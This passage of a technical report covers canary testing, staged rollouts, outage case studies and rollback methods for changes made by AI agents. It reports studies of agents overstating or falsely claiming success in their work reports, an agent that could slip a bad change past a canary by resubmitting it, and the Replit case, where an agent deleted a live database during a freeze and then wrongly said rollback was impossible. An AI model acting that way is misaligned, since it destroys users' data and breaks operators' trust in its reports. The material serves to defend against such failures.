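The operator copies live requests to the changed version, compares its answers with those of the current version, and then discards the changed version's answers. This resembles replaying recorded traffic, but the requests are live and the changed version can read current production data. Slides from a 2018 Netflix talk at QCon SF, a software conference, show a copy of the new code and a copy of the old code both receiving these copied requests, known as shadow traffic. Running both copies under the same conditions makes it easier to attribute any difference to the code.

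The operator has to block or redirect everything a shadow copy writes. This limits the test, because a later request may depend on an earlier write that never happened.

For the firewall request, a device could check each packet against the new rule list and log the verdict while still enforcing the old list. Under version A, the log would show that the new list permits the reporting service's connections, which the old list refuses. As with a replay, version B would look the same unless one of the extra addresses tried to connect to the database.

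### How many requests a canary needs

A canary's error rate means little without a comparison. The baseline is a group of servers that still runs the old version, ideally as small and as recently started as the canary, since a fresh server has empty caches and may respond more slowly. The number of requests that each group needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

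Here p₁ is the normal error rate and p₂ is the rate with the fault. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fault.

Suppose that 0.1% of requests normally fail and a faulty change raises this to 0.2%. Each group then needs about 23,500 requests, which would include about 24 failures in the baseline and 47 in the canary. A 1% canary of a service with 100 requests a second receives one request a second, so the comparison takes about six and a half hours. The time depends heavily on the size of the fault:

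| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests in each group | Time at one request a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 18 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 6.5 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 19 days |

A 10% canary would collect 23,500 requests in 39 minutes. The faulty version serves that many requests whatever the canary's size, so if the fault is mild, a larger canary mainly saves time. But a severe fault would do ten times as much damage in a 10% canary as in a 1% canary before anyone could react.

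Rare faults usually escape detection. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 21% chance of appearing in 23,500 requests. If it does appear, one more failure on top of the usual 24 won't trigger an alarm, so someone would have to notice that the error is unfamiliar. A 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once takes about 300,000 requests, or three and a half days at this rate.

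The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. A pipeline that tests four independent metrics at that level will reject 18.5% of good changes. Checking the same metric every ten minutes also raises the rate, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Lonkar points to confidence sequences, a statistical method that stays valid when someone monitors the data repeatedly. A simpler option is to stop the rollout immediately if failures surge, and otherwise to wait for the planned number of requests before making the fine comparison.

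### Canary analysis at Netflix

Netflix and Google built the open-source program Kayenta to automate this comparison. In Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, the Netflix engineer Greg Burrell calls canary analysis an essential part of the company's deployments and says that Kayenta suits changes to configuration and data as well as code. Engineers from the two companies said in a talk published by LaunchDarkly that nearly all Netflix users of the release tool Spinnaker also used the company's earlier canary system. At Google, most deployments got canary analysis by default.

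Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default method. For each metric, the software collects a series of readings, such as the error rate in each minute, from the canary and the baseline. It compares them with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the readings together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. The software then gives the metric a label such as "Pass", "High", "Low" or "Nodata".

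Operators can make missing readings for a metric count as a failure. They should do this for any important metric, because a canary that receives no traffic produces no errors. The software can also discard extreme readings before the comparison. This reduces false alarms, but it could remove the one minute of data in which a rare fault appeared.

### Waves and waiting times at Amazon

The most detailed public account of a staged rollout is a 2020 article by the Amazon engineer Clare Liguori, which AWS (2021) reprinted in a submission to the US standards agency NIST. A typical service goes through these stages:

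| Stage | Where the change runs | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One machine or container, serving at most 10% of requests in its region or zone | 1 hour |
| First wave | A region with little traffic, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second wave | A busy region, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | Several regions at once, but only one zone in each | 2 to 4 hours |

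A zone here is an Availability Zone, a group of data centres designed to fail independently of the other zones in its region. Each wave begins with its own one-box stage, and the software then typically replaces at most a third of a region's machines at once. The change reaches every region in four or five business days. Amazon still releases in stages. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference talk, describes the storage service S3 using staged regional deployments, alarms and canaries across 39 regions.

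A waiting period is useful only if the new version does some work during it. Amazon's pipelines therefore also wait for a set number of requests, such as 100 calls to a particular function. *Going faster with continuous delivery*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of waiting for 3,000 good results with no bad ones. As with clean test runs, that would put the failure rate below about 0.1% if the results were independent.

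Nobody watches most of these deployments. An alarm combines error rates, delays, processor load and other measurements, and if it goes off, the pipeline automatically restores the previous version. The one box also has its own alarm, because its failures may be too few to noticeably raise the whole region's error rate. Other rules stop a deployment from starting during an incident or when few engineers are at work.

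Some Amazon teams prefer to release when traffic is low instead. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident that supports their choice. On September 29, 2026, a deployment in Sweden cleared a service's caches at the busiest time of day. Together with two other defects, this raised traffic to the system behind the caches to about 20 times its normal level. But when a team releases at low traffic, faults that depend on load may not appear until the next morning.

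### Automatic stops at Stripe

The payments company Stripe publishes less detail. Its job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform* describes work on detecting anomalies during deployments and on "blue-green" traffic analysis. In a blue-green deployment, the old and new versions run side by side while traffic moves from the old to the new. A1 Engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* reports about 400 deployments to core services on a typical day. Each change goes through about 1.4 million tests and then runs in a mock production environment with artificial traffic.

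According to paddo, Stripe deployed its payments services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18%. The other count, 400 deployments a day, comes to well over 100,000 a year, so this one must cover fewer services. Stripe hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about the same rollback rate even if every deployment were sound, so the rate alone doesn't show how many faults the system caught.

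An operator can measure how often alerts are false before letting software act on them. Slack spent one quarter building automatic monitoring for its main web application and another confirming that the alerts matched real harm to customers, while people still decided whether to roll back changes. It then invested in automating the response.

### Feature flags

A feature flag is a setting that switches part of a program on or off while the program runs. AWS advises teams to install new code with the feature off, turn it on gradually, and turn it off again if there is a problem, so that the faulty code stays installed but no longer runs. According to paddo, Vercel, which hosts web applications, turns a feature on for 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each step.

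The feature flag that turns a change off has to exist before the incident, because adding one during an outage requires another deployment. Changing a flag also changes production, so an agent that can edit flags but can't deploy code can still alter what every user receives within seconds. Amazon sends flag changes through a pipeline with the same stages and automatic rollback that it uses for code.

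### What a canary misses

Some faults take days to appear. A program that leaks memory, for example, may run normally for three days and then crash. The program would pass a 12-hour wait, but in a rollout that takes four or five business days, it would probably crash in the first region before the last regions received it.

A staged rollout can miss faults that cause no errors. Suppose version B contains an unwanted permission, and the operator installs it on one firewall as a canary. The permission doesn't raise the error rate, so the measurements stay normal at every stage and the rollout continues to all 40 firewalls.

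Version C also passes a canary check that looks only for deterioration, because the firewalls block the reporting service both before and after the change. The operator can catch both versions by repeating the connection and refusal tests through the canary firewall before applying the rule to the next firewall. Amazon runs artificial requests of this kind against its services at least once a minute.

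Comparing a canary with a baseline doesn't reveal faults in a change that applies everywhere at once. If an agent deletes a column from a database that every server uses, the canary and the baseline fail together, so the comparison shows no difference. The same is true of changes to a DNS record, a shared access policy, or any file that reaches all machines at the same time.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

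Engineers were gradually rolling out the permissions change behind the Cloudflare outage described earlier, updating a database cluster a few machines at a time (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a query on that cluster generated the bot-detection file. Only the updated machines returned the duplicate rows that made the file too large, but each new file went to the company's whole network without a staged rollout.

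The proxy that carried customers' traffic had room for 200 features, the traits it used to recognise bots. The file normally contained about 60, but the bad version contained more than 200, which crashed the newer version of the proxy.

The gradual update also made the fault harder to diagnose. The network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again, so engineers at first suspected an attack. The permissions change went live at 11:05 UTC and the first customer errors appeared at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but engineers didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, after they sent out an earlier file.

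Customers on the older version of the proxy saw no errors, but their bot detection gave every request a score of zero. Those who used the scores to block bots therefore also blocked many real visitors. A canary check that measured only the error rate would have missed this problem.

Cloudflare sends the file everywhere quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, so waiting several hours would defeat the purpose. But loading each file on one machine first would have exposed the crash with little delay. Checking the file's contents would also have helped, because duplicates had given it more objects than usual. The Netflix slides list duplicate detection and object counts among the checks that data must pass before release. Cloudflare's remedies include treating the files it generates with as much suspicion as files from customers, and adding more switches that turn a feature off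 across the network.

### Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025

Microsoft's Azure Front Door receives internet traffic for many companies' applications, including Microsoft's own. A faulty configuration disrupted it for nearly nine hours (InfoQ, 2025). Unlike Cloudflare's file, this configuration went through a staged rollout and passed every stage.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a staged rollout in which a change goes to a few test sites, then to canary sites and then to larger waves. At each stage, error rates and delays must stay within strict limits. The sequence took five to ten minutes, because customers expect their settings to take effect quickly.

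On each server, a master process loaded the new configuration, the processes that handle traffic began to use it, and the server reported success. The master process crashed later, while clearing the old configuration from memory. By then, the health checks had passed and the rollout had continued. The completed rollout had also replaced the saved "last known good" configuration with the bad one. Restarting a crashed master process took about four and a half hours because it had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations.

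Longer waits might have caught the crash, but Microsoft also changed its health checks so that a server finishes all its processing, including the clean-up, before it reports success. The company added stages and lengthened the waits, which increased the rollout time to about 45 minutes. It has since introduced a form of shadow running, in which a process called "Food Taster" on each server loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If the configuration crashes the Food Taster, the processes that serve customers never load it.

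Three weeks earlier, the same service had an outage for a different reason. Its protection system had blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. The fault spread beyond the canary sites and reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. An agent told to clear a stuck rollout might well bypass the system too if its permissions allow it. Bilal and colleagues list canary and rollback rules among the gates that agents should not be able to bypass. Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same stages as any other change.

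### Safe intermediate states

A staged rollout puts the system into intermediate states between the old and the new, and the invariants have to hold in each of those as well. Bilal and colleagues see the main challenge as deploying a configuration without temporary violations, more than finding the configuration.

Suppose two routers, R1 and R2, carry traffic to the orders database. R1 sends it directly, and R2 sends it through R1. Engineers want to take R1's direct link out of service, so in the new configuration R2 sends the traffic directly and R1 sends it through R2.

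| State | R1 sends traffic to | R2 sends traffic to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The database | R1 | Traffic arrives |
| Only R1 updated | R2 | R1 | Traffic loops |
| Only R2 updated | The database | The database | Traffic arrives |
| After | R2 | The database | Traffic arrives |

If R1 changes first, the routers pass each packet back and forth until its hop limit runs out and one of them drops it. No packets arrive until R2 changes too. A rollout that uses R1 as the canary therefore fails even though the final configuration is correct, while one that starts with R2 is safe throughout.

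Updating 40 firewalls one at a time in a fixed order produces only 39 partly updated states, and a verifier such as Batfish can check each one. If software updates ten devices in parallel, they can finish in any order, so that group alone has 1,022 possible partly updated states.

Version A never breaks the isolation rule during its rollout, because each updated firewall permits only the approved subnet. But until all 40 firewalls are updated, some of the reporting service's connections will fail, depending on their path. The simplest solution is to keep the reporting feature switched off with a flag until the rollout is complete.

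Updates to redundant equipment need the same care. On September 30, 2026, Azure was updating pairs of network gateways one member at a time, so that the other could carry the traffic. Microsoft reports that the updated gateways counted as healthy before they had recovered their routing information, so the update moved on to the second member. Some customers lost their connection because neither gateway had its routes. After trying and failing to fetch their configuration for about 30 minutes, the gateways used saved copies. A better health check would have sent traffic through the first gateway before the update moved to the second.

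### Many agents, overlapping canaries

Agents can submit changes much faster than canaries can test them. At Vercel, agents triggered more than half of about six million daily deployments in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. paddo notes that the total includes previews that never reach users. Dauginis and Chen treat canaries as a safeguard as agent use grows in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. At their company, CloudKitchens, over 80% of service releases go through a canary.

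If each comparison takes six and a half hours and only one runs at a time, an operator can test fewer than four changes a day. Testing 50 a day requires about 14 canaries at once. If each receives 1% of traffic, 14% of all requests would go through a change that hasn't finished its test. Even if all 50 changes were sound, a 5% false-alarm rate would stop two or three of them every day.

The operator could put several changes into the same canary, but then a rise in errors doesn't show which change caused it. Amazon's pipelines respond to a serious alarm by rolling back all of a team's ongoing deployments in the region. This is safe, but it rolls back more good changes as more deployments overlap. If ten changes share a canary and each has a 2% chance of setting off the alarm, there is an 18% chance that all ten will be rolled back. The operator can find the bad change by repeatedly testing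 half of the remaining changes, but finding one among eight takes three more rounds, or about 20 hours.

Separate canaries make it easier to identify the faulty change, but they don't test changes together. Fifty changes form 1,225 pairs, and any pair might conflict when both reach the same machine. The Azure outage of October 29 began with such a combination, when two versions of the control software processed a sequence of configuration changes.

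Overlap can also spoil the comparison between the canary and the baseline. If one agent's change reaches the baseline while another agent's canary is running, the difference between the groups reflects both changes. Lonkar warns that a canary can't repair an invalid comparison. The pipeline should either keep other changes away from both groups or apply them to both equally.

An agent can get a bad change past a canary by resubmitting it after a rejection. A canary with 80% power misses the fault 20% of the time, so a bad change submitted five times has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The pipeline should detect an unchanged proposal and block another test unless a person finds that the first alarm was false.

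Some of these problems disappear if the pipeline runs changes to the same service or device one after another and lets only unrelated changes overlap. The pipeline then needs to limit how quickly it releases queued changes. Azure's gateway incident began when a temporary ban on updates expired and many updates resumed within a short period. The restarting gateways overwhelmed the system that supplied their configurations. If an alarm holds back 25 agents' changes for an afternoon, the pipeline should release them in stages.

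## Checking the live system afterwards and undoing the change

After a rollout finishes without an alarm, the operator still has to check on the live system that all 40 firewalls have the new rule and that the rule does what the engineer wanted. The lack of an alarm means only that the measurements stayed normal. The operator also needs a way to undo the change if either check fails.

### Checking a change after it goes live

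Post-change validation has five steps, shown here for the firewall request:

1. **Take a snapshot.** Before the change, software saves every firewall's rule list and the results of a few test connections, or probes.
2. **Apply the change.**
3. **Read the actual state.** Software fetches the rule lists from the firewalls again and compares them with the snapshot. The difference should match the predicted diff, which is one new line in the expected place on each device.
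4. **Run the probes.** Some connections should succeed and others should fail.
5. **Watch.** The operator keeps measuring for a set period before closing the change.

The comparison in the third step catches mistakes in applying the change, such as a skipped firewall, a duplicate line or a colleague's edit made at the same moment. It can't catch a bad proposal, because a bad proposal that is applied correctly passes the comparison. The probes can, by trying the same two connections as the tests before the rollout. The connection from the reporting service at 10.20.4.10 fails under version C, and the one from the neighbouring service at 10.20.5.1, which the firewalls should refuse, gets through under version B. The comparison is still necessary because it covers all 40 devices, while each probe takes only one path through the network.

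A refused connection doesn't prove that the firewall blocked it, because every connection fails when the database is down. Software should therefore run the probe that should connect and the probe that should be refused within seconds of each other, and look in the firewall's log for the dropped packet. Each probe should open a new connection, because many firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule changes.

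The watching period should include at least one real use of the change. If the reporting service runs its largest job at night, watching for an hour in the afternoon will miss it.

### Why the agent's own report does not count

An agent usually ends its work with a message describing what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 such reports from real sessions with developers. In 37.2% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. One unsupported detail was enough to count, so this figure isn't a failure rate. But the researchers also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a developer challenged them, and 69.3% of those had overstated the success of the task.

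In one case, a developer asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and, without looking at the database, reported that they would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code skipped every database command because each one began with a comment.

Agents also leave what they didn't do out of their reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on five review tasks, one of them a review of Terraform files. In 67.9% of runs, there was at least one file from which the agent saw no distinctive line. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8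 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Splitting a task between an agent and other software may lead to more false reports of completion. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), these reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. A pipeline in which the agent proposes a change and other software applies it divides the work similarly.

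AI agents seem to falsely report success less often when someone else can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that customer-service agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The three settings differ in other ways too, so checking may not be the only cause.

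Asking a second model to read the transcript is a weak substitute for checking the system. The best judge model in Advani's test scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and confident closing messages misled the judges. Newer models do better, at least on coding work. Yang and colleagues' detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the agent's records. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed unfaithful claims against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims.

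Those records can be wrong too. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the researchers forged a success response to a request to return a purchase. After receiving it, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished without checking the order's status. Its report would have matched its records even though no return existed.

*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes a more extreme case in which an agent deleted a company's production database and reportedly also produced false test results. The operator's own software should therefore run the validation and decide whether to close the change. The agent can read the results but shouldn't be able to edit them.

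### When the confirmation gets lost

Sometimes a change succeeds but looks like a failure. Suppose a payment service charges a customer, but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. The agent sees a timeout, retries and charges the customer again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) created this situation in 12 workflows. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the trials when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation of a successful action got lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that just retried the action duplicated it in 53% of trials. Two newer commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

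The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. It works only if the server checks the key. On the three services that checked it, agents recovered every time without creating duplicates. On five others, every retry after a lost confirmation produced a duplicate. For those services, the agent or pipeline has to read the current state before retrying.

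A pipeline's log can be misleading. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts sending traffic to a new version and then crashes while calculating its success rate. The pipeline records the deployment as failed, although the new version is still serving users.

### Why a correct change may not stay in place

Version A can pass every check and still be gone the next day. If the agent installed it directly on the firewalls and nobody updated the repository, GitOps software will remove it as an unexpected rule. In an emergency, an engineer who deletes version B by hand but leaves it in the repository may find it back on the firewalls minutes later. Some routers also discard recent changes when they restart unless someone has saved them to the startup configuration.

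People also cause drift. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives the examples of manual adjustments, settings changed during an incident, and experiments that nobody reversed. It recommends keeping the approved configuration in version control, automatically comparing the live system with it, and recording who made each change. Scheduled comparisons of development, staging and production can also reveal differences that built up over months.

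Such comparisons cover only what the tool manages. Terraform, for example, may not detect a firewall rule that someone created outside it. The operator should therefore keep running the two probes, perhaps every hour. If a colleague later inserts a broad deny rule above version A, the probe from the reporting service will fail within the hour, even if the edit went through every approval.

Software can correct drift automatically, but the unexpected setting it reverses may be the fix for a recent outage. It is safer to let the software correct only clear violations, such as public access to the orders database, and send everything else to a person.

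### Five ways to undo a change

| Method | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned rollback | Reapplies the previous files | Leaves data and outside effects as they are |
| Confirmed commit | Restores the old device configuration unless someone confirms the new one | Works only until the confirmation |
| Database transaction | Discards a group of writes | Works only until the program commits |
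| Snapshot | Restores a saved copy of the data | Erases later work |
| Compensating action | Offsets the original action | Does not erase it |

**Versioned rollback** is the simplest method, but the operator has to restore everything that changed together. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) notes that a deployment can include program images, configuration files, database schemas and secrets such as passwords. In Kubernetes, the standard rollback command restores a service's own template but not a separate settings file that the service reads.

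**Confirmed commits** protect network devices from changes that lock out their operators. The device activates the new configuration and starts a timer, which lasts ten minutes by default in the NETCONF standard. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device automatically restores the old configuration, even if the change has cut the connection an engineer would use to undo it.

The software that runs the probes should send the confirmation, and only after the probes pass. Under version C, the reporting probe fails, so the software sends no confirmation and the old list returns. If the agent sends the confirmation as soon as its command succeeds, the timer protects only against a lost connection. Each of the 40 firewalls has its own timer, so if one misses its confirmation, it will revert while the other 39 keep the rule. The operator should therefore read all the rule lists again after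 the timers expire.

**Database transactions** keep either all of a group of writes or none of them. If the third of five writes fails, the database discards the first two. After the program commits the transaction, undoing it requires another change.

Restoring a snapshot can do more damage than the original fault. Suppose an agent corrupts 12 orders at 10:00 and someone notices at noon. Restoring a snapshot from just before 10:00 would repair the 12 orders but delete every order placed since. It is better to check whether anyone has edited those 12 orders in the meantime, then copy only them from the snapshot.

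Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edit to text files that a second writer had since changed. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the second writer's work. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, it stopped without changing anything and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

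**Compensating actions**, such as refunding a wrong charge, counteract steps that have already taken effect elsewhere. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation. The compensations normally run in the reverse order of the original steps. If an agent created an account and then gave it access to a database, the undo procedure removes the access before deleting the account.

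Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever is undoing the change must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Version B can fail the third condition. Reinstalling the old rule lists closes the opening but doesn't recover data already copied. The engineer should search the database's log for connections from the 65,280 extra addresses and end any still open.

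### How a rollback can fail

After a rollback, the old version may be unable to read data the new one has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of servers that switch from storing data as XML to storing it as JSON. If a single release makes the switch and then fails, the previous release can't read the new JSON data. AWS therefore uses two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes XML. Once it runs on every server, the second starts writing JSON. If the second release fails, AWS can safely return to the first.

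Undoing a change can also leave data in the wrong environment. In a blue-green deployment, the operator can return to the old environment almost instantly by redirecting traffic, but orders that customers placed in the new environment may be missing from the old one. AWS lists complex state management among the method's drawbacks.

The saved version may itself be faulty. In the Azure Front Door outage, the rollout had overwritten the "last known good" configuration with the bad one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a snapshot of an agent's work can be technically sound and still contain a document that failed its checks, or a plan based on outdated assumptions. So the newest snapshot is not always the right one to restore.

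The undo procedure is also software and has its own bugs. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics* describes one that crashes because another upgrade has since altered the same record. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of agents that control physical machines, reports that rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts when conditions changed after an upgrade. Physical machines are very different from firewalls, but even a reliable procedure can fail when it has to run many times. If rollback succeeds on each firewall 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has only a 67% chance of succeeding on all 40.

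### Rehearsing the undo

In a rehearsal, the operator applies the change to a copy of the system, undoes it, and compares the result with the original snapshot. The operator then applies the change again, because a half-finished undo can leave something behind that blocks the next attempt. For the comparison, the operator has to define what counts as a match. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a table their test had created in an SQLite database, a small internal table remained. It was probably harmless, but a check for an exact match would have failed.

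It also helps to make a few realistic edits between the change and the undo, such as adding an order or another firewall rule, and check that they survive. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing the change by deleting the new table could also erase a row that someone else had since added to it. Comparing the database with its original snapshot would not have revealed the loss, because the two matched exactly.

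Backups need testing too, since a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, restores a saved state before each trial and checks recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) before letting the agent continue. An operator can make the same checks after a real rollback and then run the probes again. The probe from the reporting service should now fail, as it did before the change.

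### Changes with no undo

Lonkar points out that restoring an earlier configuration can't reverse an action's permanent effects outside the system. For example, a customer who has read a message will still know what it said. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore treats compensation as weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures.

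Operators can often delay the permanent step. Software can hold an email in a queue for ten minutes. A shop can ask a bank to reserve an amount on a customer's card and collect it later, so if someone finds a mistake before then, the shop only has to release the reserved amount. Before deleting a table, an engineer can block access to it for a month and see whether anything breaks.

Renaming a database column shows how to split up a larger change. Suppose an agent has to rename the column "phone" to "contact_phone". One command can do it, but any program that still asks for "phone" will fail at once. During a staged rollout, old and new versions of the program run side by side, so one of them will fail whenever the rename happens. The longer route avoids this:

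| Step | Action | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty column, "contact_phone" | Remove it |
| 2 | Release a program version that writes to both columns and reads the old one | Return to the previous version |
| 3 | Copy the existing numbers into the new column and compare the two | Clear the new column |
| 4 | Release a version that reads the new column but still writes to both | Return to the version from step 2 |
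| 5 | Stop writing to the old column | Copy recent numbers back, then return to the version from step 4 |
| 6 | Remove the old column | Restore it from a backup |

Only the last step destroys anything, and by then no program uses the old column, so the operator can wait days or weeks before taking that step. But the steps depend on one another. If the operator returns to the original program after step 3, that program will update only "phone", and someone will have to copy the numbers again before moving on.

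The agent should submit each step as a separate change with its own validation. If it puts all six into one script, it may delete the old column before anyone notices a copying error. For data migrations that can't be split up, *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, requires operators to pause writes and follow a recovery plan, because reinstalling the old program isn't enough.

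### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

Few agent systems can undo their own actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found any kind of rollback mechanism in 27 of them. It notes that undoing effects on outside systems is even rarer.

The best-known exception is described by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. It follows a rule called transactional no-regression, under which a finished repair attempt may not leave the system worse than it was before. It scores the state of the system as

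severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. A repair attempt then works like a transaction:

1. STRATUS locks the system so that none of its other agents can change it.
2. It records the current state and severity.
3. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS records how to reverse each one.
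4. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last, and the repair agent can try another plan.

STRATUS rejects commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Before it stops, it checks that the original alert has cleared, that user requests succeed and that the system's components are healthy.

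On AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, STRATUS solved nine with the model GPT-4o, while the best competing agent with the same model solved six. The researchers then removed parts of the method:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo after each failed attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed attempt, probably because each bad repair made the next one harder. With only 13 problems, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between nine and three is large. But STRATUS was slower, averaging 13.5 minutes per problem compared with under four for the competing agent.

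On ITBench, STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems, compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent. This result is less impressive than it looks, because on eight problems STRATUS benefited from a known weakness in the benchmark, which is that restarting the failed components is enough to pass.

The rule also guarantees less than its name suggests. In one of the researchers' examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Users experience the higher severity, although the other agents never see it. The guarantee also assumes that every undo works perfectly, which the researchers acknowledge is hard when an application keeps its own data or deals with outside services. Version B would still pass, because an unwanted permission sets off no alert. An operator who used this rule for firewall changes would have to count a failed refusal probe as an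 alert.

### Transactions for agents

Later systems apply the same idea to whole tasks and focus more on irreversible effects. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) places a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, happen immediately, and the software cancels them if the task fails. Changes to local files can wait until the task succeeds, and emails and money transfers always wait until then because they can't be reversed.

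In a test on customer-service tasks with 30% of tool calls set to fail, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, while most alternatives completed 0 to 7%. One simpler method, restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work, did about as well at 53%. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. These results depend on labelling each tool correctly. If someone labels an email tool as reversible, Atomix will send the email immediately.

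*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm that appears only when several steps combine. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they can expose the key. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy and holds the message until it has checked where the contents came from. It stopped all 45 risky workflows before they did harm, while the researchers' versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers also wrote the workflows, so the perfect score may not carry over to other tasks.

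These systems differ in how they handle actions that have no defined undo. The system by Perera and colleagues logs the agent's tool calls and, if the task fails, runs the matching undo tool for each. If it can't find a match, it assumes that the call had no side effects. The researchers describe this as a simplification. It is risky in production, because a missing undo tool would leave a change in place without any warning. STRATUS refuses actions that have no defined undo, and Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts unknown tools in its most severe class.

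That stricter default would block a lot of work. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 do more than read. They put 115 of those 203 in the most severe class, which includes anything that sends information to outsiders. Their ratings are drafts. A reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with about half of a sample of 148, and in most of the disagreements rated the tool as more severe.

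Undoing a change is harder when several agents share a system, because another agent may already have acted on that change. STRATUS avoids this by letting only one agent make changes at a time. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that each agent reads and writes. In one test, agents rewrote parts of a program in parallel and finished about 40% sooner than agents working in turn, but the result was broken. The planning model then identified the missed dependencies, and a revised plan that ran conflicting tasks in order succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as working in turn. With a record of reads and writes, an operator undoing version B could also find any later change that an agent had made because 10.20.5.1 could reach the database.

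## What has happened when agents changed live systems

The best-documented cases of agents harming live systems are deletions. In the first four cases described here, the agents reportedly had enough access to destroy production data or infrastructure, and no check stopped them in time. Amazon disputes one of these accounts.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform on which an agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to proceed without approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently didn't limit the agent's permissions, since its commands still ran.

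The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it and reported, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost, so an operator should check recovery options independently.

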